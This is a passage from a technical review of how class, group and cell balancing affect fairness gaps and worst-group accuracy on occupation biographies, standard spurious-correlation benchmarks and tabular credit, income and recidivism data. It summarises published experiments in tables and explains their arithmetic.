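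The looser version would change the class sizes, with dietitians falling from 1% of the data to 0.2%. *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) tested weights with the same effect. It kept the rarer gender in each occupation at a weight of 1 and reduced the weight of the other until the two counted equally. This gave an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 7.9 points. Weights that preserved the class sizes gave 80.1% and 7.1, and raising the weight of the rarer gender while leaving the other at 1 gave 79.8% and 6.9. All three schemes equalise men and women within each occupation and give similar results, so moderate changes in class size seem to matter little.

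### Subsampling against reweighting

For conditional balance, Han and colleagues obtained a gap of 9.66 points by subsampling and 13.93 by reweighting. This is puzzling, because both methods are meant to minimise the same average loss, and reweighting used seven times as much data. Reweighting was also less accurate, so a different trade-off between accuracy and equality does not explain its larger gap.

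Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the comparison and found the reverse:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.0 | 16.4 |
| Conditional balance, subsampling | 79.2 | 8.4 |
| Conditional balance, reweighting | 80.1 | 7.1 |
| Equal-cell balance, reweighting | 72.1 | 6.1 |

Eshuijs and colleagues remark that their reweighting is theoretically equal to that of Han and colleagues but performs much better. The two studies have similar subsampling results, so the difference probably comes from how Han and colleagues trained the reweighted model. The learning rate may be one cause. For the biographies, they list 0.00003 for reweighting, compared with 0.001 for subsampling and 0.003 for ordinary training. They also chose the settings with the smallest gap above a minimum accuracy, which for reweighting was only 73.7% on the validation data, whereas Eshuijs and colleagues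 used a combined score. Neither study varied these choices separately, so the cause remains uncertain, but subsampling clearly does not always outperform reweighting.

The newer figures also change the case for equal-cell balance. In the original table it appears to halve the gap left by conditional reweighting. In the repeat it reduces the gap by 1 point and lowers accuracy by 8 points. Conditional balance already makes occupation and gender independent, so the lower gap needs another explanation, which may be a change in cut-offs. Suppose the evidence for a rare occupation follows N(1, 1) in women's biographies and N(1.3, 1) in men's. If the occupation is rare in training, the model predicts it only on strong evidence, and a cut-off at 1 recognises 50% of the women and 62% of the men. If equal-cell weights make it common, the cut-off may fall to −0.5, which recognises 93% and 96%. The difference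 between the biographies is the same, but it now affects far fewer people in that occupation. The lower cut-off also produces more false positives among people in other occupations, which the gap reflects only indirectly.

Discarding six sevenths of the data, as conditional subsampling does, hurts small occupations more than the overall accuracy indicates. Eshuijs and colleagues also report an F-score that counts every occupation equally. It was 73.8 for ordinary training, 71.7 for conditional reweighting and 68.1 for conditional subsampling. Failing to recognise anyone in an occupation can also lower the gap. Two of the reinforcement learning methods in the same study recognised no one in two very rare occupations, and each of those occupations then contributed a gap of zero.

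### The gap that remains

No version of balancing brought the gap below 6 points in these comparisons. Part of the remaining gap is probably due to chance. A quarter of the biographies went into the test set, so it should contain only about 34 female rappers and 70 male dietitians, yet each of these occupations counts as much as professor in the root mean square. If a classifier's true positive rate were 70% for every combination of occupation and gender, the expected gap on a test set of this size would be about 4 points. Averaging over five runs does not remove this sampling error, because all five use the same test biographies.

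Differences between men's and women's biographies could account for more of the gap in error rates. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles, then sampled 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation gave no clue to gender. Their classifiers still guessed gender correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, helped by words such as "husband", "mother" and "women". The researchers suggest that men and women may describe the same work differently or specialise in different parts of a profession. Balancing the counts does not remove these differences. If most of the biographies that mention a particular kind of surgery are men's, a classifier that relies on such mentions will recognise fewer female surgeons, even if it was trained on equal numbers of women and men.

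Adding gender as an input makes less difference here than adding dialect did on the tweets. After ordinary training, Han and colleagues' gated model had a gap of 19.23 points with gender as an input and 15.96 without it. After conditional subsampling, the gaps were 9.20 with gender and 9.66 without. Eshuijs and colleagues also found little change when they added gender to their conditionally reweighted model, with the gap going from 7.1 to 7.2 points. A biography usually contains stronger evidence about occupation than a tweet does about sentiment, so how common each occupation is within each gender changes fewer predictions.

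### Results with language models

Researchers now often prompt a language model to name the occupation directly, without training it on labelled biographies. This leaves no labelled training set to balance, and the results from 2025 and 2026 described here do not compare the three targets. The ranking is therefore unchanged. Equal-cell balance gives the smallest gap but loses the most accuracy, conditional balance gives a slightly larger gap and loses much less accuracy, and group balance differs little from no balancing.

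Two studies of large language models show that the underlying problem persists. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.1 reached 72.44% accuracy on a reduced version of the dataset, with a root mean square gap of 28.50 points. The small classifiers had a gap of 16 points after ordinary training, although the test sets differ. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) inserted different first names into the same biographies. Llama-3.1-8B recognised pastors more often, and dietitians less often, when they had masculine names. Specialisation cannot explain this difference, since the rest of the text was identical.

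Another recent measure is harder to interpret because it includes real differences between the occupations of women and men in the dataset. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 open language models on 30,000 of the biographies and compared the distributions of occupations that each model predicted for women and for men. The distributions differed by 13.3 points for a model with 28.7% accuracy and by 28.3 points for one with 47.1% accuracy. In the training counts, the true distributions differ by 22.7 points on the same measure. A perfect classifier would therefore score about 23, and the less accurate model would look fairer than it. The true positive rate gap avoids this problem because it compares women and men within the same occupation.

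In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) come closest to a balancing experiment. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 biographies with equal numbers from each occupation. The model then had to choose between the correct occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician. Its accuracy fell from 83.37% to 80.05%, and its gap score rose from 10.32 to 13.18 despite the equal class totals. There was no matching run on unbalanced biographies, so it is impossible to tell whether class balance contributed to the increase or any further training on these texts would have had the same effect.

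## Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI: when balancing classes lowers the worst accuracy

Researchers who study spurious correlations usually work with only a few cells and report worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the cell where it does worst. Most of them use Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. The cells in these datasets are uneven in size, and the effect of class balancing depends on which cells lose examples and how often training repeats the ones that remain.

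### Four datasets and their cells

Waterbirds consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the attribute is whether the background is land or water. Background is not a protected attribute, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. In CelebA, the classifier recognises blond hair and the attribute is the celebrity's sex.

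CivilComments contains comments from online forums, each either toxic or not. The attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Black or Muslim, so it describes the people discussed, not the author. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences in which the second contradicts the first, follows from it ("entailment") or does neither ("neutral"). The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing".

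The training sets have these cells:

| Dataset | Class | Cell | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | 3,498 on land | 184 on water |
| | Waterbird | 56 on land | 1,057 on water |
| CelebA | Blond | 22,880 women | 1,387 men |
| | Not blond | 71,629 women | 66,874 men |
| CivilComments | Toxic | 17,784 with an identity | 12,731 without |
| | Not toxic | 90,337 with an identity | 148,186 without |
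| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 11,158 with negation | 57,498 without |
| | Entailment | 1,521 with negation | 67,376 without |
| | Neutral | 1,992 with negation | 66,630 without |

The table above follows the appendix of *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues print the same counts for Waterbirds but seem to have swapped "land" and "water", which makes waterbirds the larger class. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background doesn't help predict the kind of bird. The other three test sets have roughly the same proportions as their training data.

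### How class subsampling changes the counts

Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. To even the classes, an engineer discards landbirds at random until 1,113 remain. On CelebA, the same procedure reduces the 138,503 people who are not blond to 24,267. The average results are:

| Cell | Before | After class subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 |
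| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| Women who are not blond | 71,629 | 12,550 |
| Men who are not blond | 66,874 | 11,717 |

By coincidence, balancing Waterbirds by class also balances it by background. The odds ratio between bird and background stays at about 359, because weights that depend only on class cannot change it, but the correlation rises from 0.87 to 0.90. Landbirds on water, already scarce, lose about 70% of their images.

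On CelebA the correlation rises much more, from 0.31 to 0.48. But the discarded photographs come from two large cells of similar size, and all 1,387 blond men remain, so their share of the data grows from 0.9% to 2.9%. LaBonte and colleagues consider this difference decisive. They think class subsampling helps when the scarce cell belongs to the smaller class, and hurts when the larger class also contains one.

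### Worst-group accuracy in the 2022 comparison

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested these methods in 2022 on two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
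| Ordinary | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 | 79.9 | 51.2 | 64.9 |
| Class upsampling | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Cell subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| Cell upsampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |

Class subsampling lowered the worst accuracy by 3.1 points on Waterbirds and by 10.1 on CivilComments, but made no real difference on CelebA. Balancing the cells beat ordinary training on all four datasets, though only slightly on MultiNLI.

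MultiNLI's classes are almost exactly even, so class subsampling discards only 309 of 206,175 sentence pairs (0.15%), yet the score is 2.7 points below that of ordinary training. Removing so little data can hardly have caused that gap, so differences of about 3 points can come from the choice of settings and from chance. CelebA's test set adds further uncertainty because it contains only 180 blond men.

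The drop on Waterbirds would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but later experiments support it. LaBonte and colleagues found that class subsampling did poorly on Waterbirds with three families of image network. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports the same harm and finds that cell subsampling avoids it.

### Lost images or a stronger correlation?

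Class subsampling makes the background in Waterbirds a slightly better clue to the class, and it also removes more than half of the images. Class upsampling helps to separate these effects, because it gives the four cells the same weights as subsampling does but keeps every image. It scored 86.1%, compared with 82.4% for class subsampling, so the lost images probably caused most of the fall in accuracy.

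The cut-off calculation from the tweets leads to the same conclusion. Among training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds 62 to 1, so a classifier that uses the background needs strong evidence before it answers "waterbird". Class subsampling reduces that ratio to 19 to 1. For landbirds on water, the odds worsen from about 6 to 1 against to 19 to 1 against. The worst odds in the dataset have still improved, so with unlimited data the worst accuracy should have risen. On CelebA, the odds against a man being blond fall from 48 to 1 to about 8 to 1, and class subsampling removes no images of blond men.

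The score of 51.2% for class subsampling on CivilComments is harder to explain. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random subsampling may pick very few examples from the worst cell, and LaBonte and colleagues warn about a scarce cell in the larger class. Neither account fits, since the smallest cell still has about 11,600 comments after class subsampling. Subsampling may instead change the classifier's cut-offs. It raises the toxic share of comments that mention an identity from 16% to 61%, so a classifier may begin to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. But class upsampling creates the same proportions and scored 67.5%. LaBonte and colleagues and Hill and colleagues also identify upsampling and class weights, not subsampling, as the harmful methods on CivilComments. Much of the low score may be due to how the 2022 models were trained.

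### Why repeated examples cause a collapse

Upsampling can also fail on real data if training runs too long, as it did on the artificial data. LaBonte and colleagues trained on CelebA for 20 epochs, about three times the usual number of steps, without stopping early. In each epoch, the model processes as many examples as the training set contains. With class upsampling, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training and ended no better than with no balancing. Giving the smaller class more weight in the loss had the same effect.

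The proposed explanation is that the model overfits the scarce cell within the smaller class. With class upsampling on CelebA, half of all images drawn show blond people. Over 20 epochs, the model sees each photograph of a blond person about 67 times, compared with 12 times for each of the others. It can learn what blond women have in common because there are 22,880 of them, but it can memorise the 1,387 blond men without learning to recognise blond hair on men it has not seen.

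Balancing the cells by upsampling increases the repetition, so each blond man would appear nearly 590 times in 20 epochs. Hill and colleagues found the same collapse on CelebA and CivilComments with both cell upsampling and cell weights. Cell weights also caused a collapse on MultiNLI, but cell subsampling did not. Balancing the right cells can therefore still fail if the method repeats a few examples hundreds of times.

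In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain why an overparameterised model, which has more than enough capacity to fit every training example, would memorise the exceptions when it could learn the class properly. Such a model can fit Waterbirds in two ways. It can rely on the background and memorise the 240 birds on the "wrong" one, or it can rely on the bird and memorise every image in which the bird is hard to identify. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training leads to whichever solution needs less memorising. The 240 exceptions are only 5% of the images, so the model relies on the background if using the bird alone would leave more than 5% to memorise.

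Class subsampling doesn't change this trade-off, because 5% of the remaining birds are still exceptions (112 of 2,226). Cell subsampling keeps 56 images per cell, which makes half of the remaining images exceptions, so relying on the background no longer reduces how many images the model has to memorise.

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, weighting the examples so that all four cells counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst cell. The widest networks made no mistakes on the training data but misclassified more than 60% of the worst cell. After cell subsampling, an overparameterised network had a worst-cell error of 15.1%. In simulations too, larger models did worse on the worst cell when 90% of the examples followed the spurious correlation, but better when half did.

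LaBonte and colleagues, however, generally found that larger pretrained models had better worst-group accuracy when the classes were balanced in a suitable way. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, larger models did no better or did worse.

### Why weights can stop mattering

Weights can lose their effect in a simple classifier. If a straight line can perfectly separate the two classes in the training data, logistic regression without regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model simple) provably approaches the maximum-margin line when trained for long enough. This line stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, so its position depends only on where those examples lie. Multiplying an example's weight by ten therefore leaves the final line unchanged, but discarding examples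 can move it by removing some of the nearest ones.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, use this to explain why subsampling works. If one class has 10,000 examples and another has 100, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 along a single axis, the most extreme example typically lies about 3.7 standard deviations from the mean in the larger class and about 2.3 in the smaller. The larger class therefore reaches further towards the smaller one, and the boundary, which sits halfway between the nearest points, shifts by (3.7 − 2.3)/2 = 0.7 standard deviations towards the smaller class. Subsampling the larger class to 100 examples returns the boundary to the middle on average. For distributions with a fixed limit, such as the uniform distribution, sample size hardly affects the extremes, so subsampling brings no benefit.

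They treat separately the case where the classes are equal in size but the cells are not, with two large cells of one size and two small cells of another. Waterbirds has this form after class subsampling, with cells of 1,057, 56, 56 and 1,057. The boundary tilts because within each class the large cell's points extend further than the small cell's. Class subsampling can move a boundary back to the middle, but correcting the tilt requires balancing the cells.

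Deep networks behave similarly to straight-line classifiers. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for cell upsampling and by 1.5 points for cell subsampling.

### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues propose mixture balancing as a compromise between class subsampling, which discards examples, and class upsampling, which repeats them. The method first discards examples from the larger class until it is, say, three times the size of the smaller one, then samples the two classes equally often during training. It is equivalent to subsampling if the first step makes the classes equal in size, and to upsampling if that step discards nothing.

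On CivilComments, a 3 to 1 mixture keeps about 91,500 non-toxic comments and all 30,515 toxic ones. Each toxic comment then appears three times as often as each non-toxic one, compared with nearly eight times as often under plain upsampling. On Waterbirds, a 2 to 1 mixture keeps about 111 landbirds on water, twice as many as class subsampling does.

| Dataset | Best class balancing | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
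|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mixture, 2 to 1 | 81.1 |
| CelebA | Class subsampling | 74.1 |
| CivilComments | Mixture, 3 to 1 | 77.6 |

Mixture balancing beat the other forms of class balancing on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it reduced the collapse but did not match subsampling. Discarding some of the larger class matters. When LaBonte and colleagues kept all the data and just drew the larger class, for example, twice as often as the smaller one, the results were worse than with the mixture.

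The method needs no attribute labels, even for choosing the ratio. In all three datasets, choosing it by accuracy on the worst class gave the same ratio as choosing it by accuracy on the worst cell. Like any class balancing, the method leaves the odds ratio unchanged, so the gains come from repeating and discarding less data.

### Class balancing with careful tuning

In the 2022 comparison, however, class upsampling did better than ordinary training on all four datasets with well-chosen settings and stopping time. The gain was 6.2 points on CivilComments, 3.2 on CelebA and less than 1 on the other two. Only the gain on CivilComments is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Still, class balancing takes little effort, and it did no harm when tuned and stopped this way.

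However, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point using validation data (separate examples for comparing models) with attribute labels, which engineers who balance only the classes often lack. When they instead selected by average accuracy, which requires no attribute labels, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell from 76.2% to 63.1% for class upsampling, from 73.5% to 57.9% for ordinary training, and from 69.6% to 45.2% for class subsampling.

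A better criterion recovers most of that loss. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of more than 10,000 trained models, compared ways to decide when to stop without attribute labels. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class peaked cost 1.8 points of worst-group accuracy compared with the ideal moment, on average over six datasets. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy cost 15. With the worst-class criterion and no attribute labels at all, the worst-group accuracies were:

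| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| Class resampling | 70.0 | 74.1 | 61.0 | 66.8 |
| Class weights | 71.9 | 69.6 | 59.3 | 64.2 |
| Milder class weights | 71.0 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 63.8 |

The milder weights use the square root of the class size. Full class balancing raises the worst accuracy on CelebA by 12 to 16.5 points, far more than in the 2022 results, mainly because the worst accuracy under ordinary training is much lower here. The changes on Waterbirds are small. On CivilComments, full class balancing lowers the worst accuracy by 2 to 4 points, while the milder weights raise it by more than 5. This fits the success of mixture balancing on the same dataset, since both methods repeat or emphasise toxic comments less than full class balancing does.

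Tuned class balancing often helps, reliably so on CelebA, but it is a poor substitute for balancing the cells when attribute labels exist. In the 2022 comparison, cell subsampling beat class upsampling on every dataset, by about 3 points on Waterbirds and CelebA and by 4 on CivilComments.

### Repairing only the last layer

A few attribute labels can help a lot. In last-layer retraining, engineers train a network as usual, then reset its final layer and train only that layer on data the network has not seen. Earlier work had found, surprisingly, that this improved worst-group accuracy even when the new data were as skewed as the old. Hill and colleagues tried to explain this and rejected their first hypothesis, which concerned the geometry of the network's features.

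They then varied the size of the scarce cells from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, in both the original training data and the new data, while keeping the classes even and the amount of data fixed. Retraining brought a significant improvement only when the new data had better-balanced cells than the old, so uneven cells were the problem even when the classes were even. With no class balancing, retraining on equally skewed data brought no clear benefit on any of the four datasets.

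On CelebA, training with class weights had produced a network with very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining its last layer with class balancing raised that accuracy to about the level of the best class-balanced network. The earlier layers must still have contained useful information about hair colour, so the problem was largely in how the last layer used it. Retraining one layer on fixed features is also less prone to collapse. But class balancing again fell short of balancing the cells in the new data, which gave consistent further gains.

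### Even classes from the start: MultiNLI

MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, but ordinary training reaches a worst-group accuracy of only 67.6%. Of the pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. The odds of a contradiction rather than an entailment are 8.6 times as high with a negation word as without one. Weighting the classes equally does not remove this association.

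Cell subsampling removes the association, but the score rises only to 68.9%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues point out that negation words occur in only about 7% of pairs. A classifier has to learn much more than the shortcut to do well, and cell subsampling leaves it just 9,126 pairs to learn from, or 4.4% of the training set. The loss of so many examples roughly cancels the gain from breaking a mild association.

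Group DRO does much better, at 78.0%. It keeps all the data and continually shifts weight to the cells with the highest loss, so the weights depend on the model's current errors instead of the cell counts. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a similar 77.7%. Some uneven mixes may also work better on MultiNLI than equal cells. Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fall as the cells approached equal size, and they cite the 2025 paper for the finding that the best mix gives the common cells more than an equal share.

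### Are equal cells necessary, or enough?

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked whether equal cells are the only good mix. They first calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier in a model with normally distributed features, for 117,649 mixes of four cells. Accuracy averaged over the cells was 92.1% with equal cells, but a tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%. These include mixes with joint balance, where the classes are even and independent of the attribute. The best classifier in this model then ignores the attribute, however uneven the groups are, so making the cells equal does not improve it.

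Pan and colleagues then trained networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets, including variants of Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Many uneven mixes did as well as equal cells, and some did better. In one skewed version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 37.6% without balancing, 36.6% after upsampling to equal cells and 54.1% after upsampling to an uneven mix derived from their model. A less extreme target needs less repetition of examples, which may account for part of the advantage. Their figures for subsampling to equal cells contain an error, since the average accuracy over the cells is lower than the accuracy of the worst cell.

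Classes of equal size may also differ in how varied their examples are. *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (2024) shows in theory that such classes can have different error rates if their features spread out differently. LaBonte and colleagues measured how far each cell's features spread in the direction of greatest variation, using networks they trained with the best form of class balancing for each dataset. Within a class, the smaller cell almost always had the larger spread. In 9 of 12 training runs, the class with the greatest imbalance in spread also had the largest accuracy gap between its cells.

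This can produce unequal errors. Suppose that the evidence for the correct class follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 in both cells, and that the cut-off is 0. If the standard deviation is 1 in the common cell and 1.3 in the scarce one, the classifier gets 84% of the common cell right and 78% of the scarce one. Changing the weights can move the cut-off, but it does not make the evidence in the scarce cell less variable. However, LaBonte and colleagues found only a correlation, and the larger spread could result from training on few examples. They balanced only the classes, so their experiment does not show whether the spread would still differ if the cells were the same size.

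## Income, credit and court records: equal group sizes and equal base rates

Each group in a training set has a size and a base rate, which is the share of its examples that are positive. Class and group are independent exactly when all the base rates are equal, whatever the group sizes. Researchers can vary size and base rate separately in tables of personal records with one row per person.

Much of this research uses the same few datasets. According to *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021), the Adult data come from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, describes two others. The German credit data cover applicants for credit at a German bank, each labelled a good or bad risk. COMPAS holds records of criminal defendants, and the task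 is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, list these base rates:

| Dataset | Positive label | Groups | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Men, women | 31%, 11% |
| German credit | Good risk | Over 25, 25 or under | 73%, 58% |
| COMPAS | No new offence | White, African-American | 61%, 48% |

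### Four sets of weights for the same 1,000 applicants

The German data have 1,000 rows, and 81% of the applicants are over 25. With the base rates above, that gives 590 good and 220 bad risks among the older applicants, and 110 good and 80 bad among the younger. The next table shows each applicant's weight under each scheme, scaled so that the weights total 1,000.

| | Count | Group balance | Reweighing | FairBalance | Equal cells |
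|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25, good | 590 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Over 25, bad | 220 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 1.84 | 1.14 |
| 25 or under, good | 110 | 2.63 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 2.27 |
| 25 or under, bad | 80 | 2.63 | 0.71 | 1.19 | 3.13 |
| Base rate, over 25 | 73% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Base rate, 25 or under | 58% | 58% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

Group balance counts every younger applicant 2.63 times, whether good or bad, so the 15-point difference in base rates remains. Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, uses the joint-balance weights given earlier. It gives both groups the overall base rate of 70% and preserves their relative sizes.

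*FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) goes further and makes good and bad risks equally common within each group. It weights each applicant by the size of their group divided by the size of their cell. Older applicants still outnumber younger ones by 810 to 190, but each group is half good risks and half bad. A variant also makes the groups the same size, which is equal-cell balance.

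### What FairBalance guarantees

Yu and colleagues assume that all labels are correct and that the data distributions of the groups are independent. Their model is a logistic regression trained on weighted data. Within one group, let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of positives and negatives, and w₁ and w₀ their weights. Let P₁ be the model's average predicted probability of the positive class for true positives, and P₀ the same average for true negatives.

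A logistic regression with an intercept makes the weighted errors on its training data sum to zero. Yu and colleagues use their second assumption to apply this to each group separately:

w₁n₁(1 − P₁) = w₀n₀P₀.

This is exact if the model has a separate input marking each group and no penalty on its coefficients. Rearranging gives

w₁n₁ / (w₀n₀) = P₀ / (1 − P₁).

Suppose the model satisfies equalised odds in terms of average probabilities, so P₁ and P₀ are the same in every group. The right-hand side is then the same in every group, so the left-hand side, the weighted ratio of positives to negatives, must be too. Equalised odds therefore requires equal weighted class distributions, unless the classifier is perfect, in which case 1 − P₁ and P₀ are both zero and the ratio can be anything.

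The other proposition concerns a ratio of exactly 1 to 1. If w₁n₁ = w₀n₀, then P₁ + P₀ = 1 in every group. The average odds difference is half the difference between the groups' sums of true and false positive rates. When these rates are measured with average probabilities, each group's sum is P₁ + P₀, so the average odds difference on the training data is zero.

But equalised odds requires both rates to match across groups, not just their sum. The proposition permits P₁ and P₀ to be 0.9 and 0.1 in one group and 0.7 and 0.3 in another, because both sums are 1. The model would then recognise positives much less reliably in the second group and give its negatives higher scores.

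A classifier must also turn each probability into a decision. If every good risk in one group has a predicted probability of 0.52 and every good risk in another has 0.48, the averages differ by only 4 percentage points. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier accepts every good risk in the first group and none in the second.

The guarantee also does not cover people outside the training data. On the German data, Yu and colleagues measured an average odds difference, in predicted probabilities, of 0.02 on the training data and 0.09 on the test data. The training figure is not exactly zero, perhaps because they treat each combination of sex and age as a group. A model with one input for sex and one for age balances its errors for each sex and each age group, but not necessarily for combinations such as young women.

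### Tests on eight datasets

Yu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on eight datasets, randomly splitting each one 30 times into 70% training and 30% test data. The table gives median test results for four of them. Groups are combinations of sex and race for Adult and COMPAS, and of sex and age for the other two. The true positive rate gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. The odds gap is the largest average odds difference between any two groups. Both gaps use the classifier's decisions, not its probabilities.

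| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | True positive rate gap (points) | Odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 85 | 19 | 14 |
| | Reweighing | 84 | 17 | 8 |
| | FairBalance | 81 | 8 | 3 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 67 | 23 | 31 |
| | Reweighing | 67 | 11 | 7 |
| | FairBalance | 66 | 7 | 5 |
| German credit | Ordinary | 76 | 25 | 29 |
| | Reweighing | 75 | 12 | 16 |
| | FairBalance | 72 | 21 | 15 |
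| Card defaults | Ordinary | 81 | 4 | 6 |
| | Reweighing | 81 | 1 | 5 |
| | FairBalance | 69 | 17 | 13 |

On COMPAS, equalising the base rates brought most of the improvement, and the 1 to 1 ratio added little. The ratio mattered more on Adult, perhaps because high incomes are rare in that dataset and the ratio moves the cut-off. Equal-cell weights may have done the same for rare occupations.

The card data, on 30,000 credit card clients, show that a guarantee about probabilities may not hold for decisions. FairBalance reduced the true positive rate gap from 8 points to 2 when Yu and colleagues measured it with average probabilities, but increased it from 4 points to 17 when they measured it with decisions. Most clients pay their bills, so the ordinary model probably accepts nearly everyone, which leaves little room for a gap. When the classes are weighted equally, more predictions fall near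 the cut-off, and small differences between groups change many decisions.

Yu and colleagues recommend FairBalance because it had the best rank for the average odds difference in probabilities on all eight datasets. For the true positive rate gap in probabilities, reweighing had the best rank on six datasets and FairBalance on four. Someone who wants equal true positive rates could reasonably choose reweighing, especially since it lowered accuracy by at most a point on the four datasets above.

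They also tested two methods that discard records for which a model seems to depend on the protected attribute but do not equalise the base rates. These methods barely reduced the gaps. Across the eight datasets, larger differences in base rate tended to go with larger violations of equalised odds, though eight datasets are few and the models' overall accuracy also affected the pattern. On one set of student grades, where the base rates hardly differed, balancing brought no clear benefit.

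The later paper *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, by Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid, tested nine ways of resampling ten tabular datasets with five kinds of classifier, using synthetic records to enlarge small cells. Equal base rates with randomly chosen source records ranked first on average odds difference. Equal cell sizes with randomly chosen source records ranked fifth, and no resampling ranked last.

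The choice of records mattered as much as the counts. On Adult, with race as the protected attribute, ordinary training gave the disadvantaged group a true positive rate 13 points below the other group's. Equalising the base rates with randomly chosen records put the disadvantaged group 2 points ahead. When Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues aimed for the same cell sizes but favoured records near the decision boundary, its lead grew to 19 points, and to 33 with a weighted version. Selective sampling can introduce a new difference between the groups' training records even when their base rates are equal.

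### Shrinking a group or flipping its labels

Ceccon and colleagues deliberately introduced biases into training data, one at a time, whereas the balancing experiments were meant to correct existing data. They left the test data unchanged. They used five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images, and repeated each experiment ten times. To create underrepresentation, they randomly removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. To create label bias, they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative.

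The next table gives the true positive rate gap, in points, for logistic regression on the tabular data. The model predicts whether a community has a low rate of violent crime in Crime, and whether a person has a job in Folktables.

| Data and attribute | Unchanged | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
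| Adult, marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime, race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |

Removing four fifths of a group changed the gap by at most 3 points. Removing every woman from the Adult dataset widened it by 13 points, but removing all the unmarried people narrowed it by 7. A model trained without unmarried people cannot learn that they seldom have high incomes, so it probably judges them as it would married people. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a summary for the 2025 Italian conference Ital-IA, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that underrepresentation in training data matters much less than people commonly claim.

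The result fits the earlier algebra, since random removal acts like a group weight and cannot change the odds ratio. By contrast, relabelling a fifth of the good young applicants in the German data as bad would leave the younger group with 88 good and 102 bad risks and raise the odds ratio from 1.95 to 3.1.

But flipping labels also makes them wrong, so the experiment does not separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of unequal base rates. Removing only positive members of a group would change its base rate and leave the remaining labels correct. The Moji experiments with varied skew come close to this, and the gap still grew steeply without any flipped labels.

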